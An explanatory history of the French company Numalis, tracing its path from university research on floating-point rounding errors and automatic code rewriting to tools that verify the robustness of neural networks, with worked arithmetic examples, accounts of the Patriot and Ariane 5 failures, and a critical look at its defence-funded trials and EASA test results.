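# Numalis: from correcting floating-point errors to validating neural networks

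## Rounding errors and the university research behind the company

Numalis is a French software company, based in Montpellier, that sells tools for checking the calculations inside critical systems. Its founders, Arnault Ioualalen and Matthieu Martel, came from the University of Perpignan, where Martel supervised Ioualalen's doctorate. According to Numalis' *Ensuring technology serves society's best interests*, the company grew out of a project to turn that doctoral work into an industrial product meant to make avionics code more accurate. Numalis now works mostly on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. It started from older mathematics that deals with the more basic problem that computers do not calculate with real numbers.

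### Why computer arithmetic differs from real arithmetic

A computer stores most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The common "double precision" format keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. As Monniaux (2008) explains in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, nearly all processors follow the IEEE 754 rule that each basic operation gives the exact result rounded to the nearest number the format can hold. If two such numbers are equally near, the processor takes the one whose last binary digit is zero. The rounding error is the difference between the exact result and the stored one.

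A single rounding error in double precision is tiny, about one part in 10¹⁶ at most, but rounding breaks the ordinary laws of algebra. For example, the result of 10¹⁶ + 1 + 1 depends on the order of the additions. Because 10¹⁶ is larger than 2⁵³, the format's 53 binary digits don't reach down to the units, and neighbouring numbers lie 2 apart. So 10¹⁶ + 1 falls exactly halfway between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2, and the tie rule rounds it down to 10¹⁶. The second 1 is lost in the same way, so (10¹⁶ + 1) + 1 gives 10¹⁶. If the program adds the two ones first, it gets the correct answer, 10¹⁶ + 2, which the format can represent exactly.

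Later steps can make such a loss much worse. In one of Monniaux's examples, the computer adds 1 to 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰, and returns 0 instead of 1. The program normally keeps running after such an error. In *Interprétation abstraite pour la précision numérique*, a lecture on this research, Martel (2012) points out that losses of precision trigger no exception, whereas a result too large for the format does.

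### The Patriot and Ariane 5 accidents

Numalis cites two accidents to explain why its work matters. Both are standard teaching examples, and the University of Texas's *Disasters due to rounding error* lists them. But neither is a straightforward case of floating-point rounding.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the Dhahran air base had failed to track it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the system converted time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers could not hold it exactly.

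The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out the arithmetic a few months later. Cutting 0.1 off after 23 binary places leaves 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the accumulated error is

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

The radar used this time to predict where the Scud would appear next, and it ignored everything outside the predicted area. According to GAO, that area shifted by 137 metres after 20 hours of operation and by 687 metres after 100 hours. The system could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

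This was a fixed-point error: the stored constant had a set number of digits after the point, and the designers had chopped it instead of rounding it. Skeel also found that the chopped constant could not have caused the failure alone. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same 0.0001%, their difference is also off by 0.0001%, which is nothing. But programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had written a more accurate conversion routine, and they had not inserted it at all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted a chopped time from an accurate one, and the full third of a second stayed in the result. An unfinished update did as much harm as the arithmetic. (Numalis's own account has a Patriot missile flying 600 metres off course. By GAO's account the battery never engaged the Scud at all.)

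The second accident was the breakup of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. It did not involve rounding. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to one instruction in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. The instruction converted a 64-bit floating-point number related to horizontal velocity to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any exception. Its backup ran identical software and had failed the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

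The code came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which built up much less horizontal speed early in its flight. Engineers had reviewed the risky conversions and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a wide margin would keep them small enough. An analysis that bounds every variable in a program can catch this kind of mistake, but only if somebody supplies the right inputs. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and even a perfect analyser would have passed the code if it had used Ariane 4 figures.

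### Calculating with intervals

Testing cannot determine whether a program is accurate enough for every input, because a single double-precision input has more than 10¹⁹ possible bit patterns. Ioualalen and Martel's *Sardana* (2012) starts from this problem and notes that existing tools already addressed it with static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it.

The method is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser replaces each number in the program with a set that contains every value the number could take, often an interval such as [2, 3], and then carries out each operation on the sets. If it does this correctly, the final set covers every possible run, and whatever the analyser proves about the set is true of the real program. The drawback is that the set may include values that no run produces. Such a set is called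 an over-approximation.

To follow rounding errors, the analyser carries two intervals for each number: one for the value the machine holds, and one for the error, the exact value minus the machine's. Damouche and Martel (2018), in *Salsa*, give the rules. Write x₁ and x₂ for the value intervals and e₁ and e₂ for the error intervals. Then

- the error of a sum is e₁ + e₂ + r
- the error of a product is x₂e₁ + x₁e₂ + e₁e₂ + r

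where r is the fresh rounding error of the operation itself. With rounding to nearest, r is at most half a unit in the last digit of the largest value the result can take. The product rule is simply the expansion of (x₁ + e₁) × (x₂ + e₂).

Suppose a machine keeps four significant decimal digits. Let x₁ lie in [2, 3] with an error of at most 0.05, and x₂ in [10, 20] with an error of at most 0.1. Their sum lies in [12, 23]. The last digit of 23.00 is worth 0.01, so the rounding error r is at most 0.005, and the total error of the sum is at most 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.155. The product lies in [20, 60], with an error of at most 20 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 1.31. These bounds hold for every pair of inputs in the two ranges, but they assume that all the errors reach their maximum at once and in the same direction, which may never happen.

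Martel's version of the method also labels each error with the place in the program that produced it, so an engineer can see where to improve the result. In the lecture's example, the machine multiplies 621.3, which is 0.05 too low, by 1.287, which is 0.0005 too low. It stores 799.6, while the exact product is 799.988125. Of the total error of about 0.388, 0.311 comes from the second number, 0.064 from the first and 0.013 from the multiplication itself, with a tiny remainder from the two input errors combined. The smaller input error causes most of the total error because the multiplication scales it up by 621.3.

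### From detecting errors to correcting them

Fluctuat, an analyser of this type, was used on industrial code before Ioualalen's doctoral research appeared in print. Martel had co-written one of the papers it was based on, with Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot, in 2002. But Fluctuat only measures rounding errors. A thesis advertisement for 2013 from the Université de Perpignan Via Domitia, *Compilation optimisante pour la précision numérique*, states that the methods then used to check avionics did not show how to reduce the errors they found, and that reducing them by hand was slow and difficult because the arithmetic is so unintuitive.

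The Perpignan researchers proposed letting a program do the rewriting. They assumed that the original formula would be right if the computer used real numbers. Any mathematically equal formula is then also right, so a tool can choose the one with the smallest rounding error. An ordinary compiler that must preserve a program's exact results cannot regroup a sum this way, but this tool changes the result deliberately to make it more accurate.

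The obstacle is the number of candidates. Even if a + b and b + a count as the same, there are 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3) ways to group a sum of n terms, which is 3 for three terms and 2,027,025 for nine. Rules such as factoring multiply the number further. *A New Abstract Domain for the Representation of Mathematically Equivalent Expressions* (Ioualalen and Martel, 2012) addresses this with a data structure called the abstract program equivalence graph, or APEG (later papers call it the abstract program expression graph). An APEG represents an exponential number of equal formulas, but its size grows only polynomially with the size of the original formula.

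An APEG saves space in two ways. First, it groups interchangeable pieces into classes, so that a + a and 2 × a are stored as alternatives and the rest of the formula appears once. The idea comes from an earlier structure for compilers by Tate, Stepp, Tatlock and Lerner, which could grow exponentially or without limit, since a = 1 × a = 1 × 1 × a and so on. Second, an APEG limits this growth with abstraction boxes. A box holds an operator and a list of terms, such as "+" with a, a and b, and represents every way of grouping them without writing any of them out. Starting from ((a + a) + b) × c, the tool adds the version with the product multiplied out, then puts boxes wherever the same operator repeats. The resulting small graph covers a dozen formulas, including (2 × a + b) × c and (a + a) × c + b × c.

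The tool then uses the interval rules to choose a formula. Inside a box, it finds the pair of terms whose combination has the smallest error bound, joins them, and repeats until one formula remains. This greedy search is fast but does not guarantee the best formula in the box. It works well on the sum 10¹⁶ + 1 + 1. Joining the two ones adds an error of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, while joining 10¹⁶ with a 1 adds an error of up to 1, so the tool adds the ones first. The bounds are rough even in this example, because the bound given by the rules above falls from 2 to about 1, while the true error falls from 2 to zero.

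Ioualalen and Martel built these ideas into a tool called Sardana, which improves programs written in Lustre, a language in which each quantity is a stream of successive values. Halbwachs's *Parallélisme à flot de données* presents Lustre as a language for software that controls a physical system in real time, where actions are irreversible and failures are critical. This focus on control software put the research close to aviation, and the 2013 thesis project was to receive real code from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins.

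The tests in Martel's lecture were on a smaller scale. For each problem the researchers generated as many equivalent formulas as they could, ran Sardana on each one, and compared the error bounds before and after. This also shows whether the result depends on how the programmer happened to write the formula. The problems were

- sums of nine terms, in about two million groupings, with several mixes of sizes (in one, a few values near 10¹⁶ among others near 10⁻¹⁶)
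- the polynomial (x − 1)ⁿ multiplied out, with 5,670 versions for n = 5 and 374,220 for n = 6
- truncated series for cosine, sine and ln(2 + x), with up to 162,855 versions

Martel presented the results as histograms and did not report an average gain, so it is hard to say how much more accuracy a user could expect. The tests also used textbook formulas. In *Synthesizing accurate floating-point formulas*, Ioualalen and Martel (2013) aimed the same method at formulas in the source code of critical embedded systems, the market where Numalis would try to sell its first products, Spoat and Wizoat.

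### From single formulas to whole programs

Sardana handles one formula at a time, but real code rarely puts a whole calculation on one line. If a program computes x = a + b, then y = c + d, then z = x + y, each line is too short to rearrange. Damouche, Martel and Chapoutot (2015), in *Intra-procedural Optimization of the Numerical Accuracy of Programs*, solved this by having the tool record what each variable stands for and substitute it later, so the three lines become one sum of four terms. With a = 0.1, b = 0.01, c = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, the tool rewrites the sum as ((d + c) + b) + a, adding the smallest terms first. Further rules extend the method to loops and branches. Salsa, which Damouche and Martel described in 2018, extends it to functions and uses Sardana as one of its parts.

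The 2015 prototype cut the error bound by between 2.94% and 21.43% on six small programs. The smallest cut was on a PID controller, common control software that holds a measured quantity at a set value. Three years later, Damouche and Martel reported a cut of 99.54% for Salsa on a PID controller, from 4.67 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.13 × 10⁻¹⁶. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2015 test optimised the measured quantity, which could start anywhere between 4.5 and 9.0, while the 2018 test optimised the controller's response for single fixed inputs. The larger figure holds for only one starting point, so it is weak evidence for what an engineer would gain over a realistic range.

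The best result of 2015 was for a program that tracks the position of a two-wheeled robot. Damouche and colleagues list the positions that the old and new versions compute, which already differ by 0.24 after the first step (8.68 against 8.44). They interpret this as a gain in accuracy, but their own error bounds for both versions are around 10⁻¹¹. If those bounds are right, something other than rounding must explain the difference.

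These gains also depend on the input ranges the user states. Damouche and colleagues promise a more accurate program only "as long as the parameters remain in the given ranges", a condition Ariane 5 broke. Their tool improves the accuracy of one chosen variable, and they warn that the others may become less accurate.

The bounds can also be pessimistic, especially in loops. In an example from Martel's lecture, a loop multiplies a number by 0.618 twenty times. The real error shrinks, but the computed error grows because the analyser combines the errors from successive passes. Martel's remedy is to put two multiplications in each pass and track their errors separately. A loose bound exaggerates the error, and it can also lead a tool that picks formulas by comparing bounds to choose the wrong one. Damouche and colleagues therefore wanted tighter bounds, as well as statistics on how much accuracy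 the rewritten programs gain when they run.

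## The founding and the first products, 2013 to 2017

The Perpignan researchers were still extending these methods when Ioualalen began turning them into a business. In October 2013, Numalis (2013) announced that the "Numalis project" had won an 18-month place at Languedoc-Roussillon Incubation, an academic incubator in Montpellier that helps researchers start companies. Most of what is publicly known about the next few years comes from Numalis's own promotional announcements, which are good evidence for dates and prizes but much weaker evidence for how well the software worked.

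### From project to company

Montpellier's Business Innovation Centre, a start-up incubator, also took on the project after Ioualalen presented it at the "Ten Minutes to Convince" session. Numalis gives no date, but the announcement mentions help with launching the project, so the company probably didn't exist yet.

Numalis won its first national prize on 21 March 2014 in Paris, at an annual meeting of universities and businesses run by the AEF group. AEF was giving the award, for business projects by young PhDs, for the first time. Numalis (2014) reports that AEF and a jury of industrialists chose the company from ten finalists. Numalis won two more prizes within three days in December 2014. According to the company, the Languedoc-Roussillon region picked it as one of 14 winners from about 300 start-ups, and then the Order of Chartered Accountants gave it a prize for enterprise and innovation.

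In June 2015 Numalis won a place on NETVA, a programme that the French embassies in the United States run to prepare start-ups for the American market. According to Numalis (2015), the 18 winners began with three days of training in Paris, and the programme matched each with the American city that suited it best, which for Numalis was Washington, D.C.

None of the announcements of these awards mentions a test of the software, so the awards show that Ioualalen could persuade a jury, not that the software worked. The announcements don't mention any sums of money either. The project also got some press. In an undated post, *Numerical accuracy storms through the web*, Numalis thanks 14 outlets, including *L'Express* and *Libération*, for covering the problem of inaccurate calculations. The list starts with the news agency AFP, and Numalis thanks the outlets for publishing "this message", so the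 coverage may have been one agency story that the others reprinted.

Sources can differ on when Numalis began because the project came before the company. The name was in use by October 2013, and by March 2014 Numalis was calling itself a "young start-up". But the company's own history dates its founding to 2015, as does Motherbase's *Numalis*, a business directory entry. The entry also lists the company's SIREN, the nine-digit number that identifies a French business, as 814614020.

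Neither source gives the day Numalis registered, but its company number allows a rough estimate. *SITUATION AU REPERTOIRE SIRENE* (2025), an official record from the French statistics office INSEE, shows that an unrelated company with the slightly lower number 814155347 has been active since 15 October 2015. If INSEE assigns these numbers roughly in order, Numalis registered in the last months of 2015. This is weak evidence, since the order may be loose and a company's official start date can differ from the day it received its number. But a date in late 2015 would fit the other events. The 18 months at the academic incubator ended in April 2015, and Numalis would then have won its NETVA place a few months before it legally existed.

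### The founders

The company set out to industrialise Ioualalen's doctoral work, and he presented the project to the incubator and represented the company at the AEF prize. SIDO's *Arnault Ioualalen*, a speaker profile from a technology trade fair in Lyon, lists two master's degrees, one in computer science research and one in mathematical research. After his doctorate he taught and did research at Perpignan until he co-founded the company.

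Martel had a much longer research record. A Numalis team page from 2022 or later lists him as the company's scientific adviser and as an associate professor at Perpignan with more than 20 years of work on floating-point arithmetic. He seems to have kept his university post and advised the company rather than run it.

There may have been a third founder. Spaceoneers, a directory of space start-ups, lists the founders of Numalis as "two researchers in computer science and an experienced software engineer", but does not name the engineer. The company's history names only Ioualalen and Martel, and its later team page includes several experienced software engineers but calls none of them a founder. The engineer may have joined at the start and later left, or belonged to the first team without legally being a founder. The company's original statutes would normally name the first shareholders, so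 checking them could settle the question.

### Spoat and Wizoat

The earliest dated description of something close to a product is a listing for Numalis from 26 October 2015, on the website of the network of SATTs, French companies that bring public research to market. SATT's *NUMALIS* (2015) describes a single tool that finds calculation errors and suggests corrections to the program. It also promises the best possible compromise between accuracy and speed. The listing doesn't use the names Spoat or Wizoat.

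Those names appear in an undated article in EDR Magazine, a defence publication, which describes two separate products. Spoat looks for calculation errors while a programmer is writing the code, and proposes corrections. The magazine compares it to a spellchecker. Given the sum 10¹⁶ + 1 + 1, for example, such a tool could suggest adding the two ones first.

Wizoat rewrites source code to make it more accurate, so that algorithms converge faster. Many algorithms repeat a step until the answer is close enough, and rounding errors can delay convergence or prevent it. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits, and a loop starts with x at 7.011 and moves it halfway towards 7.003 on each pass, stopping once x is within 0.001 of 7.003.

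- If the code computes (x + 7.003) / 2, the first sum is 14.014. The machine stores it as 14.01, and half of that is 7.005. On the next pass the sum is 14.008, which the machine again stores as 14.01. So x stays at 7.005 and the loop never stops.
- If the code computes x + (7.003 − x) / 2, which is mathematically the same, x becomes 7.007, then 7.005, then 7.004. The loop stops after three passes.

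Wizoat could speed up a program in this way only if rounding errors were slowing it down. If a loop stops when its error reaches one part in a million, and its rounding errors are a billion times smaller than that, a more accurate version will usually need just as many passes. EDR Magazine gives no figure for the speedup.

The article gives two figures in support of Spoat, but neither is very informative. The first is that Spoat detects bugs in under two milliseconds. The article does not state how much code Spoat checks in that time, on what machine, or for which kinds of bug. Two milliseconds would be unremarkable for one short formula but extraordinary for a whole flight-control program. Speed is also of little use if a tool raises many false alarms, as Spoat might if it relied on error bounds like those of the Perpignan tools.

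The second figure is an estimate that a failed software test usually sets a programme back by four to six months. No customer has reported saving that time with Spoat. To save it, Spoat would have to catch the bug that would have made the test fail, and many software bugs have nothing to do with rounding. The article cites no independent measurement of either product, and none seems to be public.

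It is also unclear how much of the university software went into the products. Wizoat does a similar job to Sardana, and Numalis describes its expertise as a mix of abstract interpretation and code synthesis, which matches the research. But neither SATT nor EDR Magazine explains how the products work. If they used the same method, users would have had to state a range for each input, which is a demanding requirement for people who expect the tool to work like a spellchecker.

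### Was Numalis the first?

In 2014 Numalis described its software as the first automatic tools for detecting and correcting errors of this kind. Spaceoneers goes further and calls Numalis "the very first company dealing with numerical issues automatically".

Others had automated detection before Numalis. *Static Analysis of the Accuracy in Control Systems* had already described how Fluctuat detects these errors in programs written in C, a language common in embedded systems. Goubault, Putot and colleagues at CEA, a public research body, wrote the paper with co-authors from the aircraft-equipment maker Hispano-Suiza and from IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute. So a rival method had already reached two of the industries that Numalis hoped to serve.

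The narrower claim that Numalis was first to offer both detection and correction is more believable, because Fluctuat did not rewrite code. The claim about companies is harder to judge. Fluctuat does not disprove it, because CEA is not a company, but a potential customer would have cared more about whether another tool existed than about what kind of organisation had made it.

### The first intended customers

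Numalis first targeted critical avionics code, but by 2014 it was presenting itself to a much wider market. The AEF announcement lists aeronautics, space, energy, finance and defence. The SATT listing includes most of these and adds geophysical simulation. It also specifies embedded computing for aerospace and defence customers and mentions investment banks among the financial customers.

These customers all run long calculations in which small errors can build up, but they need different things from a tool. An aircraft or missile maker needs assurance, before the system is in use, that a program will stay accurate for every input it may meet. A bank or a geophysicist can rerun a doubtful calculation and may care more about getting the answer sooner. Spoat's early checking therefore suits manufacturers better, while Wizoat's promise of faster convergence is more useful to banks and geophysicists.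 The underlying research was much closer to the manufacturers' needs, since Sardana worked on control software written in Lustre. Banks and geophysicists would probably have needed a tool for other languages.

The SATT listing overstates the case for buying such a tool. It says that processors keep using larger number formats to contain rounding errors, but that the only viable solution is to write programs correctly. But a larger format is often the simplest solution, and one with a few more digits would calculate 10¹⁶ + 1 + 1 correctly in any order. The argument works better for embedded systems, where the processor may be old or small and extra digits take time and memory.

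### The move towards defence

By 2017 Numalis was focusing more on defence. According to EDR Magazine, it had earned the label of Generate, a start-up accelerator run by GICAT, the trade association for French companies in land and air-land defence and security. At the time of the article the company had seven people, four of whom formed its core team.

GENERATE confirms the connection on its website, which makes this one of the few early facts that don't come only from Numalis. It lists Numalis among the start-ups invited to a meeting on 15 October 2019 at Nexter, a French maker of armoured vehicles and artillery. About fifteen Nexter directors and managers, from departments including procurement and strategy, helped organise the day. Without the label, a small software company would struggle to meet that many people at a large arms manufacturer.

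The date Numalis entered Generate is less certain. In another undated announcement, Numalis says it became a full member of GICAT after three years in the programme. If it was still in the programme at the time of the Nexter meeting, it can't have entered Generate before about October 2016.

GICAT also helped to organise the competition that gave Numalis its most prominent early prize, the innovation award of MEDEF, France's main employers' federation. Numalis (2017) announced the award in September 2017. MEDEF had held the competition, its first national pitch contest for start-ups whose technology had both military and civilian uses, with GICAT and the start-up accelerator Starburst. The panel included members of the armed forces, industrialists and other experts. Numalis fitted the theme well because the same rounding error can occur in an airliner and in a missile.

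EDR Magazine makes a similar case for defence customers, arguing that software bugs can be catastrophic even in systems with backups, as happened with Ariane 5. It says Spoat and Wizoat could be used in everything from the command-and-control equipment an infantryman carries to aircraft, missiles and spacecraft, but it names no system that contained code checked by either product.

### What is known about early sales

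There is very little public evidence that anybody bought Spoat or Wizoat. These announcements, listings and articles include no customer names, prices, contracts or revenue figures for either product. Large companies, especially in defence, often forbid suppliers to name them, so Numalis may have had customers it could not mention. It could still have published its number of customers or total sales, but it does not seem to have done so.

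The indirect evidence of sales is ambiguous. The salaries of the company's seven people could have come from sales, grants or loans. The bank Caisse d'Épargne gave Numalis its NeoBusiness label, which the company describes as a scheme to support and finance the investments of innovative companies. The panel of bankers and experienced entrepreneurs judged a plan for growth, and the undated announcement mentions no sales. NETVA was supposed to open the American market to Numalis, but there is no sign of an American customer.

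In its company history, Numalis describes its original aim of improving avionics code and then its work on neural networks, but does not name Spoat or Wizoat. It says only that "the products we develop may have changed". The two products may have sold poorly, or Numalis may have found a better market before they had a chance to sell.

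## The change to neural networks from 2018

The change of product began with funding from the French defence procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), for a Numalis project called CALVINN, which ran from 2018 to 2020. According to Numalis' *Projects Consortium*, CALVINN aimed to define the first tools for analysing neural networks with formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically.

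### CALVINN and the reasons for the change

CALVINN brought Numalis together with experts from nine companies: ADS (probably Airbus Defence and Space), Thales, Thales Alenia Space, MBDA, Safran, Naval Group, Continental, Renault and C-S. This was unusual access to possible customers for a company that had seven people not long before. But Numalis doesn't seem to have published the budget, the experts' contributions or any measurements from the project.

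The documents explain how Numalis was able to make the change better than why it wanted to. Numalis credits the DGA's support with letting it extend its work to neural networks, and says its core expertise stayed the same. It doesn't say who proposed the idea. Weak sales of Spoat and Wizoat may have been one reason. Another may have been that the DGA was looking for AI projects. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, from the legislature elected in 2017, has a heading that describes AI as a field in which the DGA had so far invested little. Numalis's mathematics would have suited an agency trying to catch up in AI, but this is an inference.

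Numalis was promoting itself to the aerospace industry by 2019. Numalis' *News* lists its first stand at the Paris Air Show in June, followed by an Airbus event for start-ups and an Airbus seminar on AI. The launch date of its new product, Saimple, is less clear, but the product existed by 1 July 2021. Numalis' *Launch of the ConfianceAi program* (2021) reports that Ioualalen presented it that day in front of two members of the French government, at the launch of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI.

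### From rounding errors to disturbed inputs

A trained neural network is a numerical program with fixed weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the results, and passes each sum through a simple function, often max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. An analyser that can follow intervals through additions and multiplications can therefore follow them through a network. Many networks also have no loops, which removes one cause of the pessimistic bounds in the Perpignan research.

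The main difference is that the Perpignan tools tracked uncertainty from rounding errors, while Saimple tracks uncertainty from disturbances of the input, such as noise in a camera image. The analyser starts with every input within some distance δ of a given one and computes a range for each of the network's output scores. If the lowest score in one answer's range is higher than the highest score in every other range, the network gives that answer for every input within that distance, so it is robust at the given input for that δ. If the ranges overlap, the answer might change, or the computed ranges might be wider than the true ones.

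Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, which can each vary by up to δ. It computes

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score A = 2h₁ and score B = h₁ + h₂.

Without any disturbance, h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0.5, so A beats B by 3 to 2. For small δ, separate intervals give

- h₁ in [1.5 − 2δ, 1.5 + 2δ] and h₂ in [0.5 − 2δ, 0.5 + 2δ]
- A in [3 − 4δ, 3 + 4δ] and B in [2 − 4δ, 2 + 4δ].

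A is certain to win if 3 − 4δ > 2 + 4δ, so the guarantee holds for δ below 0.125.

In fact A wins for every δ below 0.5. The intervals give a smaller range because they allow h₁ to be at its lowest in A and at its highest in B, which is impossible because both scores contain the same h₁. Subtracting first gives A − B = h₁ − h₂, which is at least 1 − 4δ and doubles the guaranteed range to 0.25. Splitting into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ is greater than x₂, then A − B = 2x₂, which stays positive until δ reaches 0.5. Otherwise h₂ is zero and A − B = h₁, which is also positive. At δ = 0.5, x₂ can fall to zero and the scores can tie.

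Splitting is exact, but each max can double the number of cases, so a network with 1,000 of them could in principle need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

### Delta max

Numalis uses "delta max" for the largest δ at which Saimple can still guarantee the answer. Saimple finds it by repeatedly halving a range of possible values. A tool that used separate intervals would report a delta max of 0.125 for the network above, although the true limit is 0.5. A low delta max can therefore result from either a fragile network or an imprecise analysis.

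The intervals in this example are only an illustration, since Numalis hasn't disclosed Saimple's algorithm. The *MLEAP final report* (2024), which Numalis co-wrote for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), says only that Saimple uses abstract interpretation with several proprietary ways of representing sets of values.

Numalis has published one small trial of delta max, on networks that recognise the digits 0 to 9 in sign language. It trained one network on the original photographs and another on a set three times as large, which added copies at different brightness levels. Their accuracies were close, at 98.8% and 99.9%. Numalis then measured delta max on ten images, one for each digit. The second network's delta max was higher on all ten images and, on average, twice as large.

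This shows how the measure can distinguish two networks with similar accuracy. But ten images are a very small sample, and part of the difference could come from the analysis being tighter on one network than the other. The disturbances were also tiny, since Numalis searched for delta max between 0.00001 and 0.001. If its pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the upper limit was about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

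### Earlier tools and the claim to be first

Formal tools for neural networks existed before CALVINN. The MLEAP report cites work by Pulina and Tacchella from 2010 and describes Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Reluplex turns a network and the property to prove into a set of constraints, then solves them with a version of the simplex algorithm adapted to the max function. In 2018, the year CALVINN began, Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich published AI2, which applied abstract interpretation to neural networks, the same approach Saimple takes.

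Numalis has a better case for being first to turn such methods into an industrial product. World AI Cannes' *Saimple*, a trade-fair listing, calls the company's tool the first "SaaS solution" (software used online) for analysing and validating AI. Its closest rival is PyRAT, from CEA, which also worked on Fluctuat. According to CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed*, CEA's engineers adapted the principle behind Frama-C, their analyser for C code, and developed PyRAT while working with the energy engineering company Technip Energies. Without a launch date for either tool, it isn't possible to say which reached industry first. Numalis may well have been the first company to sell a tool of this kind as an online service, though that is a much smaller claim than inventing the method.

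### Two defence trials

In autumn 2019 Numalis started two projects under Man Machine Teaming, a French research programme on the country's future fighter aircraft. The DGA funded both.

Numalis (2019) announced FM-VNN in November under the aegis of Thales. It concerned the segmentation of satellite images, where a network labels every pixel instead of giving one answer for the whole picture. The French metrology laboratory LNE designed the experimental protocols and Numalis supplied the tools for measuring robustness. They wanted to know how a network's resistance to noise relates to its ability to classify correctly. Numalis called this the first validation strategy of its kind. The paper *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability* also claims to introduce robustness verification for segmentation. Numalis may have done this earlier, but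 it doesn't seem to have published any results that others could check or build on.

The other project, HEAXPLAIN, aimed to explain a network's choices. Numalis launched it in October with Delfox and Synapse Défense, on a subject set by Dassault Aviation (Numalis, 2019). The partners wanted to train an AI for simulated air combat by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good outcomes. Numalis helped build the training platform. It also used its tools to measure each input's relevance, meaning how much it contributed to a decision to manoeuvre or fire, and worked out how to express the results in terms a person could understand. There are no published figures for HEAXPLAIN either, so it isn't known whether the explanations were accurate or whether pilots found them useful.

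### MLEAP and the tests on aviation software

EASA needed ways to approve machine learning for aircraft, and hired Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis to study them. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)* gives a budget of €1,457,400 and a contract running from May 2022 to May 2024. The final report expresses the partners' opinions, not EASA's, and Ioualalen is one of its authors, so its praise of Saimple is not independent. The report ranks Saimple and PyRAT as the best tools for large networks, but the authors based their ratings partly on documentation and their "general knowledge of the tool", and didn't run all the tools on the same problems.

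The failures in the report are more convincing because Numalis had no reason to exaggerate them. One test used a small network that detects craters in 32 × 32 greyscale images to help a spacecraft land. The team used a modified version of ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich, and tried representing sets as zonotopes and as polytopes. Unlike separate intervals, both can represent how values depend on each other. The table shows how many of 1,312 images the tool could prove stable when every pixel could change at once.

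| Change allowed in each pixel | Zonotopes | Polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 brightness level | 1,129 (86%) | 1,212 (92%) |
| ±2 brightness levels | 72 (5%) | 157 (12%) |

Doubling a barely visible disturbance made nearly all the proofs fail. The analysis did better with polytopes than with zonotopes on the same network, so at least some of the failures came from the analysis rather than the network.

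The team got much better results from a narrower test. Gamma radiation can leave a bright streak on a spacecraft's camera image, so they let only the pixels along one line vary. For about half the images, the tool proved that the network's answer stayed the same even when those pixels could take any value from black to white. The proportion was 68% for one of the two classes and 25% for the other, which suggests that the network had learned one of them less well.

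A harder test of Numalis' own tool, Saimple, used YOLOv5, an object detector with more than 21 million parameters, which the team had trained to find dents in aircraft. The team first replaced one of the network's functions with a simpler one to speed up the analysis, but the new version was poor at finding one of the two types of dent. Saimple then analysed 48 images, with disturbances in and around each detected object, and each analysis took about 30 minutes. Every detection stayed stable when pixels could change by ±1, but with larger disturbances the over-approximation was too great to give any meaningful result.

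If each pixel in a patch of 50 × 50 can change by ±1 or stay the same, there are 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible images, or roughly 10¹¹⁹³. Numalis' *Neural network validation* argues in Saimple's favour that this is far more than testing could cover. However, the YOLOv5 test shows how small the disturbance may have to be.

Saimple also helped find bad data. In a network that classifies heart rhythms, several of the recordings whose classification became unstable were mislabeled. A developer could use such instability to clean up a training set without needing a proof for every input.

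### Stable answers can be wrong

The YOLOv5 test also shows that a robust classification can be wrong. The network classified only 61 of its 105 detections correctly, and Saimple showed that the other 44 were just as stable under the ±1 disturbance.

The calculation for the small network above also never uses the correct answer. It shows that A wins for every δ below 0.5, and if the right answer were B, the proof would still hold and the network would be wrong for every such δ. A network that always answered A would be perfectly robust but useless, because its answer wouldn't depend on the input. ANITI (2024), an AI research institute in Toulouse, distinguishes robustness from accuracy in its slides on training networks to be stable, where "stable but not accurate" is one of the outcomes to avoid.

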